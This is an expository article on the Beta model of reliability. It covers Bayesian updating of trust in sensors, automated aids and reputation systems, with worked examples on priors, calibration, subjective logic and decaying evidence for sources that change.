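# Bayesian Updating of Trust in Information Sources: The Beta Model of Reliability in Sensor Fusion and Human-AI Teams

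## Sources, reliability and verified outcomes

The Beta model of reliability is a statistical method for judging how much to trust a source, given its record of right and wrong reports. It treats the source's success rate as unknown and updates a probability distribution over that rate each time someone checks a report.

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) analysed the behaviour of people who worked with four simulated drones that photographed the ground and reported "danger" when their software detected a threat. The experimenters had set the drones to be right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. An operator in the field would not know a drone's accuracy. If she had followed up ten alarms and found a real threat eight times, she would have to judge how much to believe the eleventh.

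When eight of a detector's ten checked alarms prove correct, its observed success rate is 80 per cent, but ten checks leave its true reliability uncertain. A detector whose alarms are right only 60 per cent of the time would get at least eight of ten right about one time in six, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would get eight or fewer right about one time in four. From eight correct alarms in ten, the simplest version of the Beta model estimates reliability at 75 per cent.

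Some terms first. A source is anything that issues reports which can be right or wrong: a person, a sensor, an automated aid, an AI model. A report is one such claim, here a single alarm. When somebody later checks a report against the truth and scores it as a success or a failure, the result is a verified outcome. Reliability, written θ, is the probability that a given report from the source is correct. (Guo and Yang write r for it.)

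Verification is often slow and sometimes unplanned. Guo and Yang give the example of a household robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical check-up. The person goes to the doctor's office without looking at the calendar, and only there learns that the doctor had moved the appointment. The wasted trip gives the person a verified outcome, which is a failure by the robot.

It also matters a good deal which reports go into the count. A threat detector can be right in two ways (a hit, or a correct rejection when there is nothing there) and wrong in two ways (a miss or a false alarm). Suppose it is right nine times in ten whether or not a threat is present, and that ten images in a hundred contain one:

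| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports danger | 9 hits | 9 false alarms |
| Detector reports nothing | 1 miss | 81 correct rejections |

Ninety of the hundred reports are correct, but only nine of the eighteen alarms are. An operator who has heard that the detector is "90 per cent reliable" and gives each alarm a 90 per cent chance of being correct is badly overconfident. If she checks only the alarms, she will learn that half of them are correct, which is what she needs to know to judge an alarm, but she will never find out about the misses.

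### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A person starts with a prior for each hypothesis, which is the probability she gives it before seeing the evidence. She multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posteriors, which serve as the priors for the next piece of evidence.

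Suppose the operator thinks the detector is either faultless or broken, and that a broken one is right half the time. She gives each possibility a prior of 1/2. The detector is then correct in two checks. A faultless detector would do this with probability 1, and a broken one with probability 1/4. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for faultless and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for broken. Dividing each product by their sum, 5/8, gives posteriors of 4/5 for faultless and 1/5 for broken. The probability that the next report is correct is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did the same calculation with white and black balls in an urn in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of a book from the early nineteenth century.

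The prior matters when there is little evidence. If she had started with a probability of only 1/10 that the detector was faultless, the same two checks would have raised it to 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

A single wrong report reduces the probability of "faultless" to zero, and no later success can raise it. An operator whose detector has eight hits and two false alarms would then have to conclude that it is no better than a coin toss, because her hypotheses include nothing between perfect and useless. She can avoid this unreasonable conclusion by allowing every value of θ from 0 to 1. If she considers them all equally likely beforehand, the same procedure gives the probability that the next report is correct as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of checks plus two. With eight successes in ten checks, that is 9/12, the 75 per cent quoted above. The Beta distribution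 is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 that reduces the updating to one addition per verified outcome.

The probability that a report is true can depend on what is being reported as well as on the source's reliability. Laplace shows this in the chapter on testimony in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, where he imagines a witness known to deceive one time in ten. If a number is drawn from an urn holding a thousand and the witness announces 79, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10, the same as the witness's reliability. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white, and the witness announces white, the probability that he is right is only 9/1008, less than one in a hundred. The results differ because a witness lying about the number has 999 false numbers to choose from and will seldom pick 79, whereas one lying about a black ball can only say "white". The table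 of alarms has the same structure, since threats are rare and false alarms therefore make up a large share of all alarms. A single θ for each source leaves this out. It is adequate as long as future reports resemble the ones already checked, which users of the model have to verify for themselves.

### Three things called trust

Writers on this subject use "trust" to mean an estimate, an attitude or a way of acting, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

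In *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007), Jøsang calls this estimate "reliability trust". Following the sociologist Diego Gambetta, he defines it as the probability one party assigns to another doing something on which the first party's welfare depends. Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt make this exact in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (2002) by defining trust as the expected value of θ given the history of past encounters. The Beta model outputs this expected value, and "estimated reliability" is a less ambiguous name for it.

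Psychologists mostly use "trust" to mean an attitude. The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Guo and Yang adopt this definition. Experimenters measure the attitude by asking people to rate their trust on a scale, and this rating is called reported trust.

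Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a report, whatever trust the person states. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to action, and a later step can fail even when the person trusts the system. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on, or switching it on may be more trouble than it is worth. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do.

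Jøsang gives an example in which a person's reliance changes but their estimate of reliability does not. In a fire drill, the organisers ask people to climb down from a third-floor window on an old, decaying rope, and a sensible person refuses. In a real fire with no other way out, the same person takes the rope. Their opinion of the rope is the same, but refusing is now more dangerous. An observer therefore cannot infer a person's estimate from their reliance without knowing what was at stake, which is a problem for any experiment that measures trust by counting how often people follow advice.

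Jøsang also reports an objection from the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that models of economic dealings should drop the word "trust" because reliability, utility and risk are enough. Jøsang replies that trust management is valuable because it provides ways to collect and pass on evidence about who is reliable, which economic models of risk do not. That is a fair defence of the methods, but it gives little reason to keep the word. Williamson seems to be right about a computer weighting its sensors, because once it has an estimate of θ and a measure of how harmful errors would be, the word "trust" adds nothing. The same does not hold for people, because what they say and what they do can each differ from any sensible estimate. Guo and Yang model the ratings people give by the mean of a Beta distribution. Their model is therefore an empirical hypothesis that an attitude changes roughly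 as an estimate would, and it could be false.

### Calibration, over-trust and under-trust

A person's trust in a source is calibrated when it matches the source's actual reliability. Over-trust exceeds that reliability, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse, where people rely on automation they should have overruled, and under-trust tends to lead to disuse, where they reject automation that would have helped.

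Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite pilots who left the autopilot in charge as it crashed their Airbus A320. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. An accident alone does not establish over-trust. If a source is right 99 times in 100, a person whose trust is perfectly calibrated will still follow it the one time it is wrong. The Royal Majesty case is stronger evidence of over-trust because the crew had 24 hours to catch the error and did not.

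Calibration also depends on the source's true reliability, so a person can reason correctly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the alarms of the operator's detector are right 90 per cent of the time, but she happened to see two failures in ten. Her estimate of 75 per cent is then under-trust, though she has made no mistake. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as corresponding exactly to both a system's objective capabilities and its actual performance. Trust cannot match both when capabilities and performance differ, as they can over a short record.

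Lee and See separate calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with capability. Someone who rates a 70 per cent reliable drone about the same as a 90 per cent reliable one has poor resolution, even if the ratings are about right on average.

### Where the model comes from

Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763) asks how to find the chance that an event's probability lies between any two limits, given how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. If the event is a correct report, this is the operator's question about a source. Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society after Bayes's death, recounts that Bayes first solved the problem by assuming that all values of the unknown probability were equally likely at the start. According to Price, Bayes then worried that not everybody would find this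 assumption reasonable, and moved his reasons for it into a separate note. Statisticians still disagree about how to choose a prior.

Laplace turned the solution into the rule of succession. If an event has occurred every time so far, the chance that it occurs again is the number of occurrences plus one, divided by that number plus two. Applied to five thousand years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace added that the odds are far greater for anybody who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule uses only the record, so an engineer who knows how a sensor works may know much more about its reliability than its score shows. Laplace also warned that past throws of a coin give no information about the next if somebody changes the coin at every throw. Later versions of the model deal with milder kinds of change by giving evidence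 less weight as it ages.

Researchers extended the Beta model from events to sources of information when online trade required strangers to decide whether to send each other money. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed scoring each trader by a Beta distribution built from other people's feedback. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad give an expected value of 0.8. They let a single transaction count as partly good and partly bad, since customers are seldom completely satisfied or completely dissatisfied, and they included a forgetting factor because traders change. Mui and colleagues published much the same core model that year, citing their own 2001 technical memorandum.

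Engineers then applied the idea to hardware. In *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks*, Ganeriwal, Balzano and Srivastava (2008) had each node in a wireless network keep a Beta reputation for other nodes, so that faulty readings would not corrupt the combined result unnoticed. Guo and Yang's work on drones belongs to a later line of research, in which a person keeps the record and the aim is to predict how that person's trust will change.

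### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers support claims about the Beta model in four ways, and the results do not substitute for one another.

Mathematical analysis shows what follows from a set of assumptions. Mui and colleagues, for instance, derive a formula for how many encounters are enough to estimate θ to a given accuracy. With 95 per cent confidence, 185 encounters are enough to put the observed success rate within ten percentage points of θ, and 738 are enough to put it within five. The derivation is sound if encounters are independent, but they say in a footnote that this assumption is unrealistic when two parties deal with each other repeatedly.

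In a simulation, the researcher sets every source's true reliability and can therefore measure the error of an estimate directly. The result holds for worlds built that way. Ganeriwal and colleagues used simulation, a laboratory test bed and data recorded from sensors in the field. Recorded data include faults that no programmer thought of, but replaying the data cannot show how a network would have behaved with the reputation system switched on.

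Researchers use controlled experiments to find out how people or AI agents behave. Guo and Yang used data from 39 participants, who each completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. The experimenters had fixed the drones' reliability, so they could compare each rating with it. The participants came from a sample with an average age of 24 and worked for ten dollars plus a bonus of up to five, and nobody was in danger if a drone missed something. It is unclear how far their behaviour carries over to a ship's bridge.

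Trials of running systems reveal failures that a model's assumptions leave out. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through earlier honest sales. A model that treats past reports as a fair sample of future ones cannot guard against a source that behaves well in order to cheat later. Field evidence is also limited, because investigators seldom know the true θ and hear much more about failures than about normal operation.

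## Mathematical analysis: learning a fixed success rate

The rule of succession, which turned eight correct alarms in ten into an estimate of 75 per cent, starts from a flat prior, with every value of θ equally likely. The flat prior is one member of the Beta family. A Beta(α, β) distribution gives each value of θ between 0 and 1 a density proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

where α and β are positive numbers. When both equal 1, the powers are zero and the curve is flat. Raising α moves the curve towards 1, raising β moves it towards 0, and raising both together makes it narrower.

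### The update

Suppose the operator checks n reports and finds k of them correct. If reports succeed or fail independently once θ is fixed, any particular run of k successes and n − k failures has probability θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k). Bayes' theorem has her multiply the prior by this probability. Powers of the same quantity add, so the product is

θ^(α+k−1) × (1 − θ)^(β+n−k−1)

which is the Beta(α + k, β + n − k) curve, apart from a constant that makes the area under it equal to one. Each success has added one to α and each failure has added one to β.

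Statisticians call a prior conjugate when updating leaves it in the same family of distributions. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, call this "a particularly happy event", because a computer can then update its estimate without integration. It needs to store only two numbers, however many reports the source has filed. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that systems built on the model have been used in online auctions, file sharing, mobile network routing and multiplayer games.

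The mean of the distribution is m = α/(α + β), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1). If the next outcome is x, with x = 1 for a success and x = 0 for a failure, the new mean is (α + x)/(α + β + 1). Rearranging gives the step form:

new mean = old mean + (x − old mean)/(α + β + 1)

The estimate moves towards the new outcome by a fraction of the gap between them. The fraction is one over the evidence count plus one, and since every outcome raises the count, each one has less pull than the one before. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the numbers run as follows:

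| Record | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Fall in the mean if the next report is wrong | Probability that θ is below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.167 | 70% |
| 8 of 10 correct | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.058 | 31% |
| 80 of 100 correct | Beta(81, 21) | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 1.4% |

The two records with an 80 per cent success rate give similar means, but an operator who needs a detector that is right at least 70 per cent of the time should judge them very differently.

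More evidence usually narrows the curve, but not always. After seven successes and no failures, the distribution is Beta(8, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.10. One failure changes it to Beta(8, 2) and raises the standard deviation to 0.12. Muller uses the same two curves in *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy* and finds that the information about θ, measured relative to a flat curve, drops from 1.74 bits to 1.15. A surprising result can therefore leave the operator less sure of θ even though she has more data. Averaged over the outcomes she expects, each check still reduces the variance, multiplying it by (α + β)/(α + β + 1).

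### Choosing the prior

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed success rate. The prior mean has weight (α + β)/(α + β + n) and the observed rate has the rest, so α + β works like the number of imaginary checks made before the real ones.

*Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules*, illustrates this with films. Two people start with a Beta(14, 1) prior, so they expect about 93 per cent of films to pass a test that requires two women to talk to each other about something other than a man. Morteza watches 13 films, of which 6 pass, and Ursula watches 99, of which 46 pass. Although they see almost the same pass rate, Ursula's estimate falls to 0.53 and Morteza's only to 0.71, because his prior still has more than half the weight.

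Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, compares the usual priors meant to have no influence on the estimate, which someone who knows nothing about a source might want to use. They can give quite different results when one kind of outcome is rare. This matters because the most valuable sources seldom fail. The table applies four priors to three records. The probability column gives Kerman's figures for one event in forty trials, with the event treated here as a failure.

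| Prior | Estimated reliability, 8 of 10 correct | Estimated failure rate, 1 failure in 40 | Probability that the true failure rate exceeds 1 in 40, given that record | Estimated failure rate, 0 failures in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.75 | 4.8% | 0.726 | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.77 | 3.7% | 0.570 | 1.2% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.78 | 3.3% | 0.508 | 0.8% |
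| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0.80 | 2.5% | 0.373 | 0% |

With one failure in forty, the uniform prior nearly doubles the observed failure rate. More data does not correct this if failures stay rare. For a single failure, the posterior probability that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one rises from 0.593 at three checks towards 0.736 as the number of checks increases. The Haldane prior reproduces the observed rate exactly, but it is improper (the area under it is infinite), and after a single correct report it implies that the source never errs. Kerman recommends Beta(1/3, 1/3), which he calls neutral because it leaves the true rate about equally likely to lie above or below the observed one. That is a sensible test for someone who wants an interval for θ. An operator who wants the chance that the next report is wrong needs the posterior mean, and still has to choose between priors.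 After forty correct reports and no failures, the uniform prior gives 2.4 per cent and Kerman's gives 0.8 per cent.

Knowledge of similar sources is a better guide than any of these defaults. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, suggest giving each newcomer to a market a starting score based on the community's average. If past detectors of the same make were right 90 per cent of the time, the operator could start from Beta(1.8, 0.2) or Beta(18, 2). Both have a mean of 0.9, but the first counts as much as two checks and the second as much as twenty. After eight correct alarms in ten, the estimated reliability is 0.82 with the first prior and 0.87 with the second. The heavier prior makes sense only if detectors of that make differ little in reliability.

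### From a source's reliability to belief in its claim

Suppose the operator gives some claim a probability of 0.3, and a source with a Beta(9, 3) distribution reports that the claim is true. Suppose also that the source is right with probability θ whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is true, the probability of this report is θ averaged over the distribution, which is the mean, 0.75. If it is false, the probability is 0.25. By Bayes' theorem the claim's new probability is

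(0.3 × 0.75)/(0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.225/0.4 = 0.56

The width of the distribution does not affect this result. A source with a Beta(900, 300) distribution has a far longer record, but it would raise the probability of the claim to the same 0.56. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model of testimony, in the form given in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), also uses only the expected value of the reliability distribution to calculate the probability of the claim.

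If a record consists only of alarms, and eight of ten turned out to be real threats, the resulting estimate of 0.75 is already the probability of a threat given an alarm. Combining it with a prior for threats would count their rarity twice.

The width matters again as soon as the same source reports twice on the same claim. Imagine that a sensor with a Beta(9, 3) distribution takes two separate readings, independent given θ, and both indicate that the claim is true. If it is true, both readings are correct. The first is correct with probability 9/12, and a correct reading would turn the distribution into Beta(10, 3), so the second is correct with probability 10/13. If the claim is false, both readings are wrong. The first is wrong with probability 3/12, and an error would turn the distribution into Beta(9, 4), so the second is wrong with probability 4/13. The likelihood ratio, which is the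 probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is

(9/12 × 10/13)/(3/12 × 4/13) = 90/12 = 7.5

Substituting the mean for θ gives 0.75²/0.25² = 9. This is wrong because it treats θ as known to be 0.75, when the readings may agree only because the sensor is worse than it seemed and has erred twice. With the prior of 0.3, the correct ratio gives the claim a probability of 0.76, while the ratio of 9 gives 0.79.

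That gap is small, but it grows quickly with more readings. For ten agreeing readings, the correct ratio is 663, while the shortcut gives 3^10, or 59,049. The error is smaller when the sensor has a longer record. For two agreeing readings from a Beta(900, 300) sensor, the correct ratio is 8.98. Two different sensors with independent Beta(9, 3) distributions give a ratio of 9, because an error by one is no evidence that the other is unreliable. If a shadow in an image causes a detector to err, it will probably cause the same detector to err on a second look. The readings are then not independent given θ, and even 7.5 is too high.

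A source that is usually wrong can be as useful as one that is usually right, because the operator can reverse its reports. If a source with θ known to be 0.2 reports that a claim is false, her probability that the claim is true rises from 0.3 to 0.63, just as it would if a source with θ = 0.8 reported that it was true. For a yes-or-no claim, a source is uninformative when θ is one half, since either report is then equally likely whether or not the claim is true. With more possible answers, the uninformative value is lower. If there are five answers and the source's errors fall evenly on the four wrong ones, a report is uninformative at θ = 0.2, while at θ = 0.3 it makes the named answer 1.7 times as well supported as any rival. Reversal is also less useful with five answers, because knowing that one is wrong still leaves four others.

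Some models exclude such sources. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* assumes that partly reliable sources are more reliable than a randomiser but less reliable than a truth-teller. This may be a fair simplification, but an operator whose prior includes this assumption can never learn that it is false. Every Beta distribution avoids this problem because it gives positive density to all values between 0 and 1.

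### Separate rates for each true state

Using a single θ assumes that the source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* instead uses p, the probability of a positive report if the claim is true, and q, the probability of a positive report if it is false. A truth-teller has p = 1 and q = 0, while a randomiser has p = q, whatever their shared value.

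The Beta model can easily include this by keeping one distribution for the hit rate, updated only when a threat was present, and another for the correct-rejection rate, updated only when there was none. When an alarm sounds, the operator multiplies the prior odds of a threat by the mean hit rate divided by the mean false-alarm rate. When the detector reports nothing, she multiplies them by the mean miss rate divided by the mean correct-rejection rate.

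The second distribution helps when a broken detector never raises an alarm. In a hundred images with ten threats, such a detector is right ninety times. With one θ and a flat prior, its estimated reliability is 91/102, or 0.89, and its silence would lower the probability of a threat from 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent. With two rates and flat priors, the estimated hit rate is 1/12 and the estimated rate of correct rejections is 91/92. Silence then lowers the probability only to 9.3 per cent, close to the correct value of 10 per cent for a detector that provides no information.

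The drawback is that the estimate for whichever state is rarer improves more slowly. Only ten of those hundred checks involve threats, so the estimate of the hit rate is about as rough as any other estimate from ten checks. The operator also has to check cases where no alarm sounded, because alarms alone are not enough to estimate either rate.

### Graded and partial outcomes

Many reports are neither simply right nor simply wrong. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to any number of outcome levels, with one count for each level. In Jøsang and Haller's version, the predicted probability of level i is

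(r_i + C × a_i)/(C + total number of ratings)

where r_i is the number of ratings at that level, a_i is the level's base rate (its probability before any ratings arrive), and C is the weight of the prior.

They compare two services on a five-level scale from "mediocre" to "excellent", with C = 2 and equal base rates. One service has received ten ratings of "average", and the other five of "mediocre" and five of "excellent". The Dirichlet model predicts "average" with probability 0.87 for the first service, and each extreme with probability 0.45 for the second. Converting the ratings to a single score between 0 and 1 gives both services 0.5, as would a Beta distribution that counted each "average" rating as half a success.

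A flat prior over 100 levels requires C = 100, so a hundred ratings in a row at one level would raise that level's predicted probability only to about one half. Jøsang and Haller call this counterintuitive and keep C at 2, accepting that the prior is no longer flat when there are more than two levels.

Other designers keep the Beta distribution but add fractions to its parameters. The trust estimator in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), built for groups of sensing agents, reduces each observation to a value v and a confidence c, then adds c × v to α and c × (1 − v) to β. A value of 0.8 with confidence 0.5 thus adds 0.4 to α and 0.1 to β. Without the confidence term, an observation with v = 0.5 would add half a success and half a failure, raising the evidence count by one. That is reasonable for a report that was half right, but wrong when the checker could not tell whether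 the report was right, because she has learned nothing and the distribution should not change.

Jøsang and Ismail also weight each outcome according to what was at stake, so feedback on an expensive sale counts for more. This stops a trader from building a reputation out of trivial sales. The weighting is harder to justify statistically, because one sale with a weight of five narrows the curve as much as five independent sales would.

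### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic presents the same information in a form meant for people who do not want to read density curves. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, calls its basic object an opinion. An opinion divides a total of one into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. In the usual conversion, r successes and s failures give

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

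Eight correct in ten gives a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate, here one half, and adding the result to the belief gives 0.75, as before. With eighty correct in a hundred, the uncertainty falls to 0.02.

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object that the conversion has changed. In Jøsang's 1997 version, α was 1 + b/u. By 2003, α was 2b/u plus twice the base rate, and a later book draft replaced the 2 with a free constant. They conclude that the versions are inconsistent and that at least one must be wrong.

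A proof by Muller makes this matter much less. He shows that, for a flat prior, any positive constant gives an exact two-way translation between opinions and evidence, in which merging two opinions matches adding up their evidence. The constant sets the unit for measuring uncertainty, and no value is the true one. Mixing conventions can still cause errors, though. Someone who reads the opinion above with the 1997 formula will recover four successes and one failure and estimate reliability at 0.71.

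Muller also gives this uncertainty, u, a meaning in information theory. If two values of θ are drawn at random from the Beta curve after n checks, the average information lost by using one to predict outcomes generated by the other is exactly 1/(n + 2) nats, or half of u. He remarks that the proof does not seem to explain why the two should coincide.

Because u depends only on the number of checks, ten successes in ten and five in ten receive the same uncertainty. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) argues that this is a mistake. It agrees that 100 good outcomes in 200 should inspire more confidence than one in two, but holds that certainty should also fall when the evidence conflicts. Its measure of certainty, the area of the Beta curve that lies above the flat one, has both properties. The standard deviation also reflects the conflict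 in this example, at 0.08 for ten in ten and 0.14 for five in ten. However, the number of checks determines how far the next outcome will move the estimate, while the standard deviation indicates how far the estimate may be from θ. A system that reports a single "uncertainty" should make clear which of the two it is reporting.

### What the model assumes

The results so far depend on a constant θ, exchangeable outcomes, correct verification, and checks that nobody has chosen according to their likely result.

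ElSalamouny and colleagues call the Beta model static, and give the example of an agent that switches between a normal mode and a "do not disturb" mode. Such a switch can distort the estimate for a long time. Suppose a source has been right in 80 of 100 checks when a fault reduces θ to 0.2. The estimate will take another 100 checks, on average, to fall to 0.5. By then its standard deviation will be under 0.04, so the operator will be confident in a value that was never the source's reliability. Giving old evidence less weight shortens the delay. Wang and colleagues state a related condition, that a source's conduct does not depend on incentives or on whom it is dealing with.

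Outcomes are exchangeable if every ordering of the same successes and failures is equally probable. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence, and it amounts to thinking that order carries no information. De Finetti's theorem shows that an infinite exchangeable series of successes and failures behaves exactly as if someone had drawn θ from a distribution and then generated independent outcomes with that success rate. An operator who accepts exchangeability can therefore reason about θ, though the theorem does not establish whether her distribution over it should be a Beta. Whether AI agents treat order as irrelevant is an empirical question.

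The textbook *Bayes Rules* demonstrates that the order of the data does not affect the result, using an imagined timetable for Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. One of ten participants gives the most severe shock on the first day, 17 of 20 on the second and 8 of 10 on the third. A prior of Beta(1, 10) becomes Beta(27, 24) whether the days are taken in this order or in reverse. If the rate had been 26 in 40 throughout, at most one of ten participants would give the most severe shock on only about one day in 1,850. A sensible investigator would ask what was different about the first day. The proof is sound, but the final Beta distribution does not show that the first day was unusual.

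Dependence between outcomes mainly makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If a flock of birds sets off ten false alarms, the operator has seen something closer to one failure than to ten. Jøsang and Ismail therefore require that nobody count the same feedback twice. Double-counting a record of eight successes in ten trials would barely change the mean, from 0.75 to 0.77, but would cut the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.09.

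Errors in checking shift the estimate itself. Let the checker score a report wrongly with probability e, regardless of whether it was correct. The recorded success rate then tends to θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ)e. With θ = 0.9 and e = 0.1 this is 0.82, and more data will only make the operator surer of it. She can undo the error if she knows e, since (0.82 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.9. No such correction is available when the checker leans on the source, for instance by reading its answer before deciding what the truth is. The recorded rate can then approach one whatever θ may be. (When nobody can check at all, the operator needs a different calculation.)

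Selective checking has similar effects. Suppose half of a source's reports concern easy cases, where it is right 98 per cent of the time, and half concern hard ones, where it is right 82 per cent of the time. Overall θ is 0.9, but an operator who checks only the reports that look doubtful, and so sees only the hard cases, will estimate it at 0.82. The bias can also make a source look more reliable than it is. Jøsang and Ismail observe that negative feedback is difficult to elicit, and if customers report every good sale but only half of the bad ones, a trader with θ = 0.8 will appear to have θ = 0.89. Choosing when to check based on the source's past record does not cause this bias, because the distribution already includes that record.

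### What consistency guarantees

When all these assumptions hold, the Beta model is consistent, meaning that the distribution concentrates around the true θ as the number of checks n grows without limit, whatever positive α and β the operator started with. Its standard deviation shrinks roughly as the square root of θ(1 − θ)/n, so halving it takes about four times as many checks.

Consistency guarantees that the estimates eventually converge, but not how quickly. Ursula initially expected 93 per cent of films to pass, and after 99 films her estimate was 53 per cent. Someone who started with the pessimistic prior Beta(5, 11) and watched the same films would estimate 44 per cent. Their estimates would start 62 percentage points apart and still differ by 8 points after 99 films. With a hundred times as many films and the same pass rate, the gap would be about a tenth of a point.

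Very high reliability takes especially long to establish. From a flat prior, an operator needs 298 correct reports without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that θ exceeds 0.99, and 2,994 to be equally sure that it exceeds 0.999.

The guarantee also assumes that the checks continue. Suppose an operator starts from Beta(1, 1) and stops using any source whose estimated reliability falls below 0.4. A failure at the first check lowers the estimate to 1/3, so she has a 10% chance of discarding, after one check, a source that is right 90% of the time. Her estimate is correct given what she has seen, but she will collect no more evidence that could raise it.

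## Mathematical analysis: sources that change

An operator who keeps checking a source can still be slow to notice that it has become worse. Suppose a detector gets 90 of its first 100 checked alarms right, and then a fault cuts its reliability to 0.5. From a flat prior, the operator's distribution when the fault occurs is Beta(91, 11), with a mean of 0.89. In the next n checks she will see, on average, n/2 successes and n/2 failures, so her estimate will be about

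(91 + 0.5n)/(102 + n)

This falls to 0.7 when n = 98. For almost a hundred checks, she puts the detector's chance of being right above 70 per cent, although it is no better than a coin toss. A longer good record lengthens the delay. After 900 successes in 1,000, the same fall would take 998 checks, because the plain model gives the oldest outcome as much weight as the latest.

### Forgetting at a fixed rate

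The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade. ElSalamouny and colleagues analyse exponential decay, in which the operator multiplies all past evidence by a decay factor r, between 0 and 1, each time a new outcome arrives. From a flat prior, with x = 1 for a success and x = 0 for a failure, the update is

new α = 1 + r(α − 1) + x

new β = 1 + r(β − 1) + (1 − x)

The latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it r, the one before that r², and so on. However long the record, the weights cannot add up to more than

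1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.9, the operator therefore never remembers more than ten outcomes' worth of evidence. The prior adds two, which limits the evidence count to 12. With r = 0.5 the limit is 4. (ElSalamouny and colleagues prove this bound, although their discussion of it quotes lower figures for both values.)

After five successes, a failure lowers the plain model's estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. With r = 0.5, the same failure lowers the estimate from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so one failure roughly cancels five successes.

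For the faulty detector, r = 0.9 works much better than keeping all the evidence. Just before the fault, the remembered evidence amounts to about nine successes and one failure, so the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. After k more checks, the average estimate is (6 + 4 × 0.9^k)/12, which falls to 0.7 after about five checks.

Decay makes the estimate noisier. If many detectors with θ = 0.9 were each checked a hundred times, their decayed estimates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.09/(1 − 0.9²))/12, or about 0.057. Under the plain model, the standard deviation would be 3/102, or about 0.029.

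The decayed estimate is also too low, at 0.83 for a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the evidence decays but the prior does not. Even a source that is always right cannot score above 11/12 with r = 0.9, or 3/4 with r = 0.5. An operator who used r = 0.9 and required an estimate of 0.95 would therefore reject every source.

*A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) lets the prior fade along with everything else. This removes the bias but makes the model overconfident. After fifty successes in a row with r = 0.9, the weight on failure has shrunk from 1 to 0.005. The model then gives the next report only about one chance in 2,000 of being wrong, which is too low for a memory equivalent to ten outcomes.

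A sliding window is a simpler way to forget old outcomes. The operator uses only the most recent ones, such as the last ten. The table compares the four methods on the same detector.

| Method | Average estimate before the fault | Standard deviation of the estimate | Checks until the average falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.89 | 0.029 | 98 |
| Window of ten, flat prior | 0.83 | 0.079 | 4 |
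| r = 0.9, prior kept | 0.83 | 0.057 | 5 |
| r = 0.9, prior fades too | 0.90 | 0.069 | 7 |

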